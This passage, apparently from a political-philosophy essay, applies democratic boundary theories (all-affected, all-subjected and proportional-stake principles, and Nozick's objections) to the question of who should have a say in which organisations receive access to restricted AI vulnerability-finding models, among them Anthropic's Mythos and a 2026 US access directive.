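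One repair is to include everyone whom any option on the ballot might affect, which in the example means all four countries. This seems fair, since the losing countries end up less safe than they could have been, but it lets whoever writes the ballot choose the voters. The programme might have offered the place to a maker of cheap cameras, or considered releasing the model to everyone, and then other people would have been at risk. Goodin's version therefore includes anyone whom any possible outcome of any possible question might affect. For almost any powerful body, that is nearly the whole world. Goodin accepted this result, which he described as "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

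Goodin has since qualified this a little. In *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011), he holds that in an ideal world the right to vote need not be limited, but what people vote about still should be. In *Global democracy* (Goodin 2010), he answers the complaint that a worldwide vote is a fantasy by arguing that countries did not become democratic by starting with votes for all. The early steps included limits on the ruler's arbitrary power and ways of holding the ruler to account.

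Fung thinks Goodin dismissed the "actually affected" version too quickly. Two neighbouring towns might each govern themselves and do each other no harm. Their border isn't wrong just because moving it a few streets east would have given them slightly different voters, who might have made different decisions. But if one town later builds a power plant that sends toxins into the other, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions. On this reading, the principle is a standard for repeatedly correcting boundaries as effects become visible, so it doesn't have to fix one permanent demos in advance.

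This answers the charge of incoherence, but the correction comes after the damage. That is tolerable for a power plant that will run for forty years, but less so for a flaw that attackers use for a month and then abandon. Fung's reading suits an access programme with a record, which both companies' programmes had by December 2026, better than it suited the first list in April.

A middle version would include the people whom a decision will probably affect. This can become circular again, because the chance that a decision affects someone depends partly on how likely each option is to win, and so on who votes. One way to avoid this is to consider each realistic option separately and include anyone who has a good chance of being affected under at least one of them. Someone then has to decide what counts as a good chance. If 100 million people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious loss,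 a 1% threshold excludes all of them, although about 10,000 would be expected to suffer the loss. Counting a changed risk as an effect would include them, but it would also make the electorate enormous.

| Version | Who would have had a say in the April list | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Actually affected | People whose risk of loss changed because of the organisations chosen, including those who install the partners' patches late | Nobody can identify them beforehand, and many remain unknown afterwards |
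| Probably affected | People likely to gain or lose under at least one realistic list, such as regular users of the largest suppliers' products | Somebody must estimate the chances and set a threshold |
| Possibly affected | Nearly everyone, including people without a computer who depend on hospitals, banks and power companies | It makes the whole world the electorate for one company's choice of customers |

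For most decisions, these versions produce very different groups. Fung notes that a school board in Sacramento does not regularly affect people in Massachusetts, though one can just about imagine a decision that would. Access decisions are unusual because even the narrowest version includes hundreds of millions of people across most countries, since they all use products from the same few suppliers. Rejecting Goodin's worldwide demos therefore does little to shrink the problem.

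### A say in proportion to the stake

A large electorate would matter less if people with little at stake had little power. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is how much the choice between the available options affects their interests, which include their wellbeing as well as money. Feeling strongly about a question does not raise a person's stake. On this view, equal votes are right where stakes are roughly equal, as in most national elections, and someone with no stake gets no vote.

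They give three arguments for making people's power proportional to their stakes. First, equal power can be disrespectful, because it lets people who are barely concerned overrule those who are deeply concerned. Second, giving people the most power over the decisions that affect them most gives them more control over their own lives. The third argument is a theorem. Let I(x) measure how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a function that gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, x wins exactly when the weighted gains of those who prefer x exceed the weighted losses of those who prefer y. The vote therefore selects the option with the higher total of f(I), and it cannot produce a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats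 x, as ordinary majority voting sometimes does.

In the invented example of countries A and B, much depends on how a stake is measured. The company with the restricted model is based in A. A has 4 million machines and patches them quickly, while B has 6 million and patches them slowly. The chance that attackers would have found the flaw even without an early search is q.

| Measure of a country's share | A | B |
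|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 40% | 60% |
| Exposure after an early patch | 14% | 86% |
| Difference between an early patch and no early search, if q is 25% | 34% | 66% |
| The same difference, if q is 33% | 73% | 27% |
| Difference between a head start and public release | 40% | 60% |
| Actual say | All of it, through the company | None |

Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a party's stake as the difference between two options for that party, and they insist on measuring it separately for each pair of options. B's stake is therefore not its 86% of the exposure, much of which would exist whatever the company did. If q is 25%, early patching adds about 11 million machine-weeks to B's exposure and cuts A's by about 6 million. Early patching would then raise total exposure, and B, with two thirds of the power, can block it.

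If q is 33%, B still loses, but much less than A gains, so B's share falls to 27% and A outvotes it. B would have won with one vote per machine, so a say proportional to stakes can protect the losing side less than an equal say. The function f can change this if B is poorer. For example, if each machine-week counts three times as much in B as in A, B's share rises to 52%. If q is about 37%, the two options are equally good for B, so B has no stake and therefore no say, even though 6 million of its machines are at risk.

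Nobody has measured q, so whoever estimates it would in effect set the voting weights, and that would most likely be the company that holds the model. This is a good reason not to base access decisions on finely calculated weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat proportionality as a guideline and say the essential point is that power should rise with stakes. Even a rough version would give B some power, and it currently has none.

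Other critics object to unequal votes on principle. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say, since otherwise some people stand above others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes this objection but rejects it for votes weighted by people's stakes in a decision. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a compromise from Goodin and Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and can spread it across decisions as they choose. A hospital worker in B could then put much of their voting power into decisions about software security and ignore other matters, without ranking above anybody else.

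Proportionality can still give outsiders a say. Song notes that it can be more radical than equal votes, because a US trade decision may affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many US citizens, and the Latin Americans would then deserve the larger say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept consequences of this kind and think their principle calls for some form of world government.

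### Influence without a vote

Fung wants to avoid a world government. On his interpretation, a person has a claim to influence over an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect that person's important interests. Because this applies only to organisations, it doesn't give the suitors in Robert Nozick's example a vote on whom a woman marries. It does apply to private companies, which is essential here. Fung and Sean Gray open *The All-Affected Principle*, their introduction to a 2024 volume of essays, with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet. He means to do good, but some regions gain and others lose, and none of them chose him. Early patching in the two-country example has the same structure.

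Each person can be a member of many such circles at once. A nurse in Lima might belong to Peru's electorate, a trade union and the circle around an AI company, with a different kind of influence in each. Fung distinguishes four kinds, according to whether people act deliberately and whether their influence passes through someone else. For an access programme, they might look like this:

- **Active and direct:** a federation of Latin American hospitals negotiates with Anthropic over which suppliers should get the model next.
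- **Active and indirect:** Peruvians elect a government that takes up the matter with Washington or in an international body.
- **Passive and direct:** Anthropic attends to the interests of foreign customers because it wants their business, without their having to ask.
- **Passive and indirect:** professional norms among security specialists lead the selectors to think about users who patch slowly.

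Fung thinks any of these can satisfy the principle, usually in combination. This addresses the worry that nobody has time to vote on the affairs of every organisation that affects them.

Counting passive influence risks making the principle too easy to satisfy. Miller objects that a job applicant "influences" the selection committee by sending in a good application, which is very different from taking part in the decision. Passive influence is also unevenly distributed. Fung's main example of the passive, direct kind is the power of investors, whom politicians try to please because the economy depends on them. Foreign banks have a little of this power over an AI company, but a public clinic with no budget for AI has almost none. Fung does say that any institution built on the principle must leave substantial room for active influence, and he does not claim that existing international bodies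 and norms provide enough of it. With these qualifications, the interpretation has some force, and the procedures of December 2026 satisfy it poorly. A foreign hospital can apply to use a model, but neither company offers it a way to comment on who else should have access.

### Changing membership, unknown stakes and hostile voters

Whelan objected that the principle needs a new set of voters for every decision. Fung agrees, but replies that companies, agencies and local governments already deal with many overlapping groups. Song finds this reply inadequate because people might spend most of their effort arguing about who belongs. The political theorist Ian Shapiro has pointed out that courts settle similar questions when they decide who suffered harm and may sue, but Song expects such questions to be much harder to settle across borders.

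The complaint has less force against access programmes than against government in general. Two companies run the programmes and decide the same sort of question month after month, so a standing group of representatives could serve for several years without anyone recounting the people affected by each application. Suppliers that send out updates over the internet can also estimate how many machines they reach in each country. These estimates could guide the choice of representatives but not settle it, because they would miss people such as patients whose hospital shuts down.

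Uncertainty about stakes is a more serious problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the objection that officials who knew everyone's stakes would know the best decision and need no vote. They answer that a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, not which option that person favours, so people still have to express a preference. With early patching, though, the people of B may not know which option is better for them, because that depends on q, which they cannot judge. A vote on whether to search for flaws early would mostly reveal how they feel about q.

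People abroad can judge better than anyone in California which of their hospitals have no backup systems, whether a bank failure would hurt them more than a power cut, and how many weeks their administrators need to install an update. The case for giving them a say is therefore strongest on questions of priority and timing, such as whether water suppliers should come before banks or how much warning to give before a patch appears. It is weak on technical questions about individual flaws.

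Access decisions affect attackers too. A criminal gang loses income when Microsoft repairs Windows, so the principle, read literally, would give the gang a vote. Miller calls interests like the gang's, which are opposed to those of most of the group, "sinister interests". He thinks people with such interests have no claim to take part, however much they stand to lose.

The proportional version can deal with the gang without excluding it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by a theory of justice, and no plausible theory counts a thief's interest in stealing. They also argue that convicted criminals should usually keep the right to vote, because they still have ordinary stakes in political decisions. A hacker, for example, needs working hospitals as much as anyone else. The gang's members would then have the same say as their neighbours, with no extra say because of their lost income.

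The principle is harder to apply to states that attack foreign systems. Governments may speak for their people, but some also employ teams that collect unpatched flaws. Such a government might ask for a delay, saying that its hospitals are slow to patch, and use the time to break into another country's hospitals. Governments could have a say over priorities without seeing the details of unrepaired flaws, which would limit the damage but not remove the conflict of interest.

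### Whether democracy needs a bounded people

Song and Miller reject the principle as the main way to define a demos because they think it would undermine democracy. Song starts from political equality, which requires equal rights and a real opportunity to influence decisions. That depends on money, information and motivation, which are harder to equalise among billions of people or in a group that keeps changing. It also depends on solidarity, meaning enough concern for one another that people will listen, compromise and pay for those who are worse off. States have had time to build up some of this solidarity.

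Miller also argues that over many votes in a stable group, each member can expect to win fairly often, provided the same majority doesn't win every time. In a demos assembled for one decision, the minority usually gets nothing, and it has no later chance to win.

The evidence on size is mixed. Song cites studies that found the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta, with little difference among the rest, but a statistical comparison by Andrew Rose found that larger countries scored somewhat better on common measures of democracy. Song replies that those measures set a low standard. One of them rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

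These are strong reasons against dissolving states into a worldwide electorate, but much weaker reasons against giving people abroad a say in an access programme. Anthropic's selection panel is not a democracy whose solidarity newcomers could dilute, and letting foreign hospitals speak to it would take no American's vote away. The argument does apply to the US government's part in the reviews, because that government acts for a bounded people whose members may reasonably object to sharing control of it. Song also allows the principle to supplement state boundaries, as long as this is consistent with political equality among existing citizens.

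Miller's idea of a well-ordered democracy suggests a different remedy. Ideally, a group makes decisions that apply only where its members live, on matters that are properly theirs to decide. When this fails, the group can include more people, but it can also narrow the range of decisions it makes alone. A company whose choices affect most countries might therefore hand some of those choices to another body instead of enlarging its own panel. Miller thinks some valuable international rules can come only from negotiation between states, without direct democratic control.

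*Who Should Decide?* (2024) objects that the debate over who should have a say treats democracy as an ultimate value, and argues that we should first ask why anyone should decide democratically at all. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, holds that a state's democratic legitimacy depends only on its own citizens. If this is right, US officials may not need permission from Peruvians to allocate access. But the argument doesn't extend to Anthropic or OpenAI, because a company has no citizens who could make its decisions legitimate.

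### What the figure of 100 million leaves out

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it estimated that for most new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That claim is about affected interests and counts in the company's favour, since Anthropic did not pick members only by what they would pay or how many Americans they serve.

Anthropic published no method for the estimate. The figure describes how many people an attack could affect, but the value of access also depends on how much the model lowers the chance of an attack. Suppose one supplier has 200 million users and careful engineers, so access lowers the chance of a major attack by 0.1 percentage points. Another has 20 million users and neglected code, so access lowers the chance by 2 points. Access would spare an expected 200,000 people in the first case and 400,000 in the second, though only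 the first supplier passes the 100-million mark. The figure also doesn't measure severity, so losing email for a day counts the same as missing dialysis.

Counting the people a supplier reaches also favours companies with a worldwide market. Fewer than twenty countries have at least 100 million inhabitants. A company whose software runs every hospital in Peru could reach about a third of that number, even if an attack on it would harm Peruvians more than an attack on any global supplier. Anthropic applied the estimate to most members but not all, so it was evidently not a strict entry requirement. But a selector who ranks candidates by reach will tend to put companies like the hospital supplier last.

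Better arithmetic could correct these faults, but the people counted would still have no say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, and, as a separate demand, that people should represent themselves whenever possible. They accept trustees for small children and future generations, who cannot speak for themselves. A careful estimate by Anthropic might partly meet the first demand, but it cannot meet the second, because adults in Peru and Kenya can say what they need. Anthropic's expertise does not change this. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that experts should have influence by convincing others, and that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests.

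Fung takes a broad view of influence, but he defines it in terms of interests or preferences that people have avowed, and the 100 million had avowed nothing to Anthropic. They therefore had no influence in his sense, even if their number affected the decision by helping their suppliers get onto the list. Their opinions could not affect it. If most Peruvians believed that hospitals should come before banks, the selectors had no regular way to find out, and no obligation to respond if they did.

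To satisfy the principle, people abroad would need to be able to tell the selectors what they stand to lose, through representatives they choose and early enough to change the result. They would also need to be able to challenge the company's estimates and get an answer. All of this depends on knowing what the company has decided. Anthropic did not name the new members, so a hospital in Lima cannot tell from the announcement whether the maker of its software is among them.

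## Whether outsiders are ruled, harmed or only left unhelped

A hospital in Lima could have three different complaints about a decision in California on access to AI cyber capabilities. The decision might forbid the hospital to do something, under threat of punishment. It might make the hospital less safe. Or it might make a hospital in Ohio safer without changing the Lima hospital's safety. Under the all-affected-interests principle, each complaint is grounds for giving the Lima hospital a say, because its interests are at stake in all three cases. But people treat such complaints very differently in everyday life.

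A health officer who orders people into quarantine is ruling them, and in a democracy they can claim a part in making the quarantine law. A laboratory that lets a virus escape harms its neighbours, who can demand precautions, a warning and compensation. A vote on the laboratory's research would be a poor substitute for these. A doctor who gives the last dose of a scarce drug to one patient leaves another unhelped. The doctor has neither ruled nor harmed the second patient, who can still demand fair consideration.

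People who must follow orders lose some control over their own lives, even if the orders are wise, and having a say in those orders restores some of it. People who are harmed lose health, money or safety, so they mainly need protection or repair. People who are only left unhelped lose nothing they had, and they have a claim only if whoever made the decision had a duty to help them or to choose fairly.

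Here, a decider harms people if it makes them worse off than they would have been had it left them alone. By that measure, the company's early search harms country B, the slow patcher in the invented example, if attackers were unlikely to find the flaw themselves. That harm doesn't become a benefit because the company could have done something worse by releasing the model publicly, just as a robber who takes half the money in a wallet doesn't benefit its owner by leaving the rest. The comparison with public release is a much better defence if a rival was about to release a similar model, because B would then have faced the greater danger whatever the company did.

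### People who have to obey

Under the all-subjected principle, people have a say in a decision if it binds or coerces them, not merely if it affects them. Robert Dahl had earlier defended giving a say to everyone affected, but by 1989 he was writing that a demos should include all adults "subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". Miller generally prefers the all-subjected principle in an essay reprinted in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (edited by Bowman, 2022). It gives a vote to citizens who live under a whole body of laws and would otherwise be at the mercy of whoever makes them, but not to job applicants, since an appointment doesn't bind the people who fail to get it.

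Supporters disagree about what counts as subjection. Andrić (2020) collects several versions. In Ludvig Beckman's, for example, a legal rule has to bind a person, while in an earlier one of Miller's, the decision has to coerce them. Most citizens are both bound and coerced, but people abroad can be one without the other, because a state may pass laws for foreigners that it can't enforce, or use force where its laws don't apply.

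In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) used the coercion version to argue that no democracy has a right to control its borders alone. He reasons that a democracy must justify its coercive power to everyone subject to it, by letting them take part in the decisions as free equals, and that border controls, with their guards, fences and prisons, subject foreigners to coercion as well as citizens. He concludes that foreigners must share in setting border policy, or must at least have shared in delegating it to the citizens. He leaves open whether they would do this through world institutions, treaties or rights to take part in another country's politics. He also thinks that foreigners with little use for entry should have less say than those who badly need it.

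Most foreigners never try to enter the United States, so the argument depends on a distinction between actually coercing people and subjecting them to coercion. Abizadeh sets four conditions for a threat to subject a person to coercion:

1. The state lets her know that it intends to bring about some outcome, such as prison, if she performs a certain act.
2. She believes that the act plus the outcome would be worse for her than neither, which gives her a reason not to act.
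3. The state makes the threat because it expects to give her that reason.
4. She believes that the state is able and willing to carry out the threat.

Abizadeh holds that these conditions are enough to subject her to coercion if the outcome involves physical force against her. The threat actually coerces her only if she also refrains from the act at least partly to avoid the outcome. A Zambian who slips across the US border and one who never wanted to go are therefore both subject to coercion, though the threat stopped neither of them. Abizadeh compares them to a slave who has a kind master and no wish to leave, but who would be beaten for trying. The slave can lack independence despite having plenty of good options.

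Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replied that border controls prevent people from acting but don't coerce them. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, explains that coercion makes a person do something, whereas a state that keeps someone out stops one specific act and leaves other options open. On Miller's view, prevention can restrict freedom without giving anyone a democratic claim.

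In one of Miller's examples, Jane tells Peter that she won't come along if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant. She has made one option less attractive, but she hasn't coerced him. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, agrees, but then supposes that Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going there. She would plainly be coercing him, even though he could still choose any other restaurant. The law against murder also forbids one kind of act and leaves people free to do almost anything else. If preventive laws of this kind needed no democratic justification, neither would much of criminal and property law.

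Abizadeh has the stronger argument where the threat involves force, but it is less clear that everyone under such a threat should get a say. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state needs democratic authorisation only from people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely, so not from tourists, for example. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a vote does much for the person under threat. In *The Tale of the Slave* (1974), 10,000 masters vote on what their slave must do, and in the last step they count the slave's ballot with their own. Nozick asks at which step the slave became free. A Peruvian with one vote among billions might ask the same, though Abizadeh rejects simple majority voting by the world's population for a similar reason.

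### When a company refuses or a state forbids

Suppose the hospital in Lima applies for a restricted model and the company turns it down. The refusal contains no threat, and the hospital can still do everything it could do before. The company is like Jane when she declines to come along, so Abizadeh and Miller would both have to conclude that the refusal alone doesn't coerce anyone.

But the company can refuse effectively only because laws protect its property. If the hospital's staff broke into its servers and copied the model, they could go to prison. Those laws may well meet Abizadeh's conditions. He discusses a similar case of Miller's, in which a man keeps trying to enter a neighbour's house. The householder doesn't owe the intruder a democratic justification for shutting the door, but the legislature owes one to everybody subject to the law on trespass. By the same reasoning, the hospital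 might deserve a say in the laws on stealing AI models, but not in the decision it was complaining about, Anthropic's choice of which organisations to supply.

An export control involves a state as well as the company. The state may forbid the company to supply foreign organisations without a licence, which clearly binds the company. If the state also threatens to punish foreigners who evade the rule or pass the model on, the rule binds the hospital too. A control this broad also raises a question about self-government in Peru. Criddle, a law professor who studies laws that reach abroad, argues that each nation is entitled to determine the laws that govern it within its own territory.

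If the control threatens only the seller, the hospital's position is harder to classify. The company may be willing to supply the hospital, but a state blocks the sale. No one threatens the hospital's staff with force, so Abizadeh's sufficient condition for coercion isn't met, though he leaves open that other acts that remove people's options in advance may also be coercive. A naval blockade threatens the ships and not the people on shore, yet those people might reasonably say that the blockading power is coercing them. But by that reasoning, a rule that stops a Californian company from selling a product would coerce every possible customer on Earth. A blockade, however, cuts people off from nearly every supplier, while an ordinary sales rule cuts them off from one. By that measure, a control on one company's model looks more like an ordinary sales rule, and controls that closed off every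 comparable model would be closer to a blockade.

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of refusal they have received, because Anthropic's rules don't make clear what power US officials have over its highest tier.

### Laws that apply to the whole world

Some people prefer the all-subjected principle because they expect it to keep the electorate roughly as it is. Goodin, quoted by Miller, predicted in 2016 that they "will be sorely disappointed". States now pass many laws that apply to everyone everywhere, such as the USA PATRIOT Act's ban on giving material support to terrorists. If being subject to a law means being answerable in court for breaking it, the whole world is subject to this ban, and the principle implies that the whole world should have had a vote on it. Goodin adds in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people tend to abandon the principle quickly once they see this.

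With the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, Goodin has examined ways to avoid the result. Their chapter in the volume edited by Bowman turns on how to read a law that applies under some condition. Let x be a person, y the condition and O the obligation:

- Narrow reading: for every x, if y is true of x, then x has obligation O.
- Wide reading: every x has the obligation to do O if y.

A hypothetical law might require anyone who holds a restricted AI model to keep it encrypted. On the narrow reading, the law binds only the few organisations that hold such a model, and only they should vote on it. On the wide reading, it binds everybody, because a shepherd in Kenya is also obliged to encrypt such a model if he ever gets one.

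The narrow reading gives the vote to some odd groups. Goodin and Arrhenius point out that only sausage makers, and not the people who eat the sausages, could then vote on a Bavarian law about making sausages, and that polluters could vote on pollution laws while the people who drink the water could not. Similarly, software makers would have a say in a law on how soon they must publish a patch, because it binds them, but a clinic that will suffer if the patch comes too late or too early would have none.

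A mixed reading takes the law's territory narrowly and its content widely, which gives every resident a vote on every law of their country. This is close to current practice, but in *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) object that its supporters choose it only for that reason. Another proposal includes anyone to whom a significant proportion of a country's laws apply. But the number of laws means little, since a legislature can put the same duties into one statute or twenty. Judging the laws by their importance to a person instead amounts to judging how much they affect that person. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

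Miller replies to Goodin that people don't gain a claim to a vote on a law merely because it could apply to them. Being subject to a law matters, he argues, when it shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others, and few foreigners know that US law could apply to them. He would rather have states stop making laws that reach people abroad in this way than give the world a vote on them. A government could follow this advice by controlling what its own companies export and leaving foreign holders of a model to be regulated by their own governments. It would then lose legal control over any model that went abroad, which few governments would accept for a tool that can find flaws in almost any system.

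### Nozick's suitors and orchestra

Goodin and Miller disagree about which people deserve a vote, but both think that some stake or subjection can create a claim to one. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, denied that being affected, however deeply, gives anyone a right to a say. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will shape all five lives, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him for its success, and the musicians stood to lose good jobs if he retired, but they had no right to a say in that either. Nozick accepted that the woman and the conductor might have to consider the others, but he held that the decisions were still theirs to make.

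Applied to Anthropic's first list, the argument would run like this:

1. People may decide what to do with themselves and with what belongs to them.
2. Other people's stake in such a decision gives them no right to a say, unless the decision violates their rights.
3. Claude Mythos Preview belonged to Anthropic.
4. Lending it to some organisations and not to others violated nobody's rights.
5. Therefore, no outsider had a right to a say in who received it.

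The examples support the first premise better for persons than for property. A vote on a marriage or a retirement would force someone to live with a stranger or keep working. Making a company supply a customer it dislikes isn't comparable, and many countries require this of railways and power companies. Nozick opposed much regulation of this kind, so the practice doesn't refute him, but people's disgust at a vote on a marriage doesn't carry over to a vote on a customer list.

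One objection to the third premise is that such models learn from text and code written by people all over the world, many of whom never agreed to its use. That might entitle programmers to payment, but it gives no claim to a patient in Peru who has never written any code.

A better reply is that Anthropic had a monopoly on a tool that others wanted. Nozick himself thought that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But he did not extend this to a researcher who invents a cure and sells it only on her own terms, since without her there would be no cure, and others remain free to look for one. Mythos was more like the cure than the water hole, and Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year. The reply would be much stronger against a state that reserved such models for its allies and also kept other countries from buying the chips to build their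 own. Even then, a monopoly usually gives outsiders a claim to be supplied on fair terms, not a claim to a vote.

Critics can also dispute the second premise by appealing to dependence. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, holds that no people should be dominated by another state or a multinational corporation. In the republican tradition he belongs to, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life as they please, even if they never do. A clinic that can't open its patient records without software from a few foreign companies is to some extent dominated by those companies.

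Nozick argued that depending on something doesn't give people a right to decide what happens to it. If you lend some people your bus for a year and they arrange their lives around it, they still have no right to vote on its use when you return as agreed and want it back. This is convincing if the borrowers can go back to living as they did before. A clinic that gave up paper records years ago can't, so its dependence gives it a serious complaint against the companies that supply its basic software. Its complaint against Anthropic is weaker, because clinics managed without Mythos until April 2026.

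The strongest reply is that an access decision can create new risk, and it applies to the fourth premise. The rejected suitors lose something they hoped for, but the woman's choice doesn't make anyone more likely to rob them. An access decision can make attacks on some people more likely, because attackers can learn from the resulting patches where the flaws were. Nozick's theory forbids harms that violate rights, and he admitted that it is hard to say how small a chance of such a harm also counts as a violation. So he can't simply assume that owners may impose whatever risks they like on others.

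The fourth premise is false for patches of this sort. A defender of Anthropic's partners could reply that criminals carry out the attacks and that the patch gives every clinic the means to stop them. But suppose a locksmith discovers that a popular lock opens with a hairpin and publishes the repair along with the defect. If the locksmith knows that half the town will need months to fit the repair, and could easily warn them first, the locksmith wrongs them by not doing so, even though the burglars are to blame for the burglaries.

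This still entitles the town to care, but not to a vote. Having a say becomes important when outsiders' interests conflict in ways that care can't resolve. For example, a longer delay before publication might protect people who are slow to patch but endanger those whom attackers have already found. People in each group know best which danger they can bear. Nozick's objection refutes the idea that everyone with a stake has a right to vote, but some outsiders can still reasonably demand to be heard.

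### Four cases

The following cases involve a company in country A and a clinic in country B that installs patches late. In each case, someone at the clinic demands a say.

| What the company does | All-affected-interests principle | All-subjected principle | Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds the tool | A say only if a missed benefit counts as an effect | No say | No say |
| Builds it and uses it only on its own code | The same | No say in how the company uses it | No say |
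| Shares it with chosen defenders, whose patches expose the clinic | A say | No say | No say, but perhaps a claim against the risk |
| Gives a defender in B access and later withdraws it | A say for the defender, and for the clinic if it uses the defender's software | A say only over rules that still bind the defender | No say beyond what the contract promises |

If the company never builds the tool, the clinic has no particular claim against it, since thousands of other firms didn't build it either. If attackers get such a tool elsewhere, the clinic may wish the company had built one, but the company has only failed to help. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle would still give the clinic, and everyone else in the world, a vote on every laboratory's research plans, which is a good reason to reject that version here.

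If the company builds the tool and uses it only on its own code, and that code runs on its own servers, the company publishes no patches and the clinic is as safe as before. But the company could now help the clinic at a modest cost, and perhaps nobody else could. This gives the clinic a stronger claim to help, just as a strong swimmer who walks past a drowning child does something worse than a person who never learned to swim.

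Nozick would not let anyone enforce that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he still held late in life that a society may enforce only respect for negative rights, meaning rights against interference. People who believe duties of rescue are enforceable will disagree, but they too would demand help for the clinic, not a vote. The clinic does have one complaint about harm, because thieves could steal the model and use it for attacks. Anyone they might attack can demand that the company guard it well.

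Sharing the tool with chosen defenders changes the clinic's position most. If attackers were unlikely to find the flaw themselves, the early patch puts the clinic in more danger than before. The clinic can demand that the company and its partners reduce this risk where they reasonably can, for instance by warning hospitals before a patch appears or helping them install it. Its claim is weaker if it has the staff to install patches but doesn't. If attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, the clinic can't complain that the search made it less safe on average, even if it later suffers an attack that nobody would otherwise have made.

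This case also counts heavily against relying on the all-subjected principle alone. Other people's decision exposes the clinic to a new danger, but the clinic gets no say because nobody has given it an order. It would get a say if the danger came from a rule about when it must install its patches, even if the chance of an attack were identical.

For the last case, suppose the company lets a maker of hospital software in B use the tool. The maker's ten testers find ten flaws a month without the tool. With it, the maker finds forty, and it lets six of the testers go. Then the company withdraws access without notice, and the remaining four find four flaws a month. The maker now finds 36 fewer flaws a month than it would with continued access, and six fewer than if it had never had the tool.

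The gap of 36 is mostly a benefit that the company stopped providing, and the firm has no general right to keep it. The gap of six is a harm, because the firm would not have dismissed its testers if the company had never offered the tool. How responsible the company is for that harm depends on what it led the firm to expect. In Nozick's example, the people who borrowed the bus knew when its owner was coming back. Anthropic's current terms let it end access at any time if it sees policy violations, so a firm that dismisses its testers under those terms takes on part of the risk. It could still reasonably ask for reasons, some notice and time to finish repairs already under way. Clinics that use the firm's software never saw the terms and took no such risk, but the six missed flaws make them less safe too.

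The all-subjected principle gives no clear result here. A firm in B that signs a contract under Californian law is subject to that law for that contract. Goodin and Arrhenius ask whether an Australian author who signs with a British publisher should therefore get a vote in Britain, and few people would think so. The author chose to sign and could have gone to another publisher. The firm in B also chose to sign, but if the contract still forbids it to reuse the tool's findings after the withdrawal, it must obey a rule and gets nothing in return.

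The firm's complaint changes if a government orders the withdrawal, as the US government did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The company then has no choice either, and a promise of notice in its contract cannot bind the officials who gave the order. Those officials act for American voters, not for the firm in B.

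## What governments can authorise for people at home and abroad

An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to make access decisions. Voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and it can make agreements with other governments. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its power over Anthropic to bar all foreigners from the company's two newest models. Its standing to make that decision for a clinic in Peru depends partly on what American voters can authorise.

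### From American voters to people abroad

The case for letting the US government make access decisions might run like this:

1. American voters have given their government a mandate to govern the United States.
2. That mandate covers companies based there, including what they may sell abroad.
3. Anthropic is one of those companies.
4. Therefore, the government may tell Anthropic which organisations to supply.
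5. Supplying some organisations and not others changes how exposed people abroad are to attacks.
6. Therefore, the government may decide how exposed those people will be.

Most people would accept the part of the argument about the government's power over Anthropic. Democracies control exports of missiles and poisons, and few people think the buyers must agree first. But telling Anthropic whom to supply is different from deciding how much danger Peruvians must live with. To justify the second, the argument needs another premise, that authority over a company includes authority over everyone its actions endanger.

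Suppose a government orders the operator of a dam to open its gates at night because the capital would otherwise flood. The operator must obey. Citizens whose fields are flooded can sue, or vote against the government at the next election. Farmers across the border whose fields are also flooded can't vote against that government, and for them the order only shifts the blame from the operator to the government.

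A defender could reply that a government may protect its own people without asking foreigners, as when it closes a port during an epidemic. This is a good defence of many refusals to help, because a government that withholds something from foreigners isn't claiming to decide for them and so doesn't need their authority. But it covers only refusals that are proportionate to the danger, so it wouldn't justify flooding farmers abroad to keep the capital's car parks dry.

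A mandate makes things worse for people abroad in one respect. A company that sells in most countries has commercial reasons to keep customers in all of them, whereas a government answers to voters in one country, many of whom want it to put them first. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, endorsed the June order with the words "American First. Always", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

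### The June directive

Both models, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for some Glasswing members, were three days old when the order came. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government told the company to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

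The order named only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains that no existing system could block a foreigner in the United States while admitting an American in Australia.

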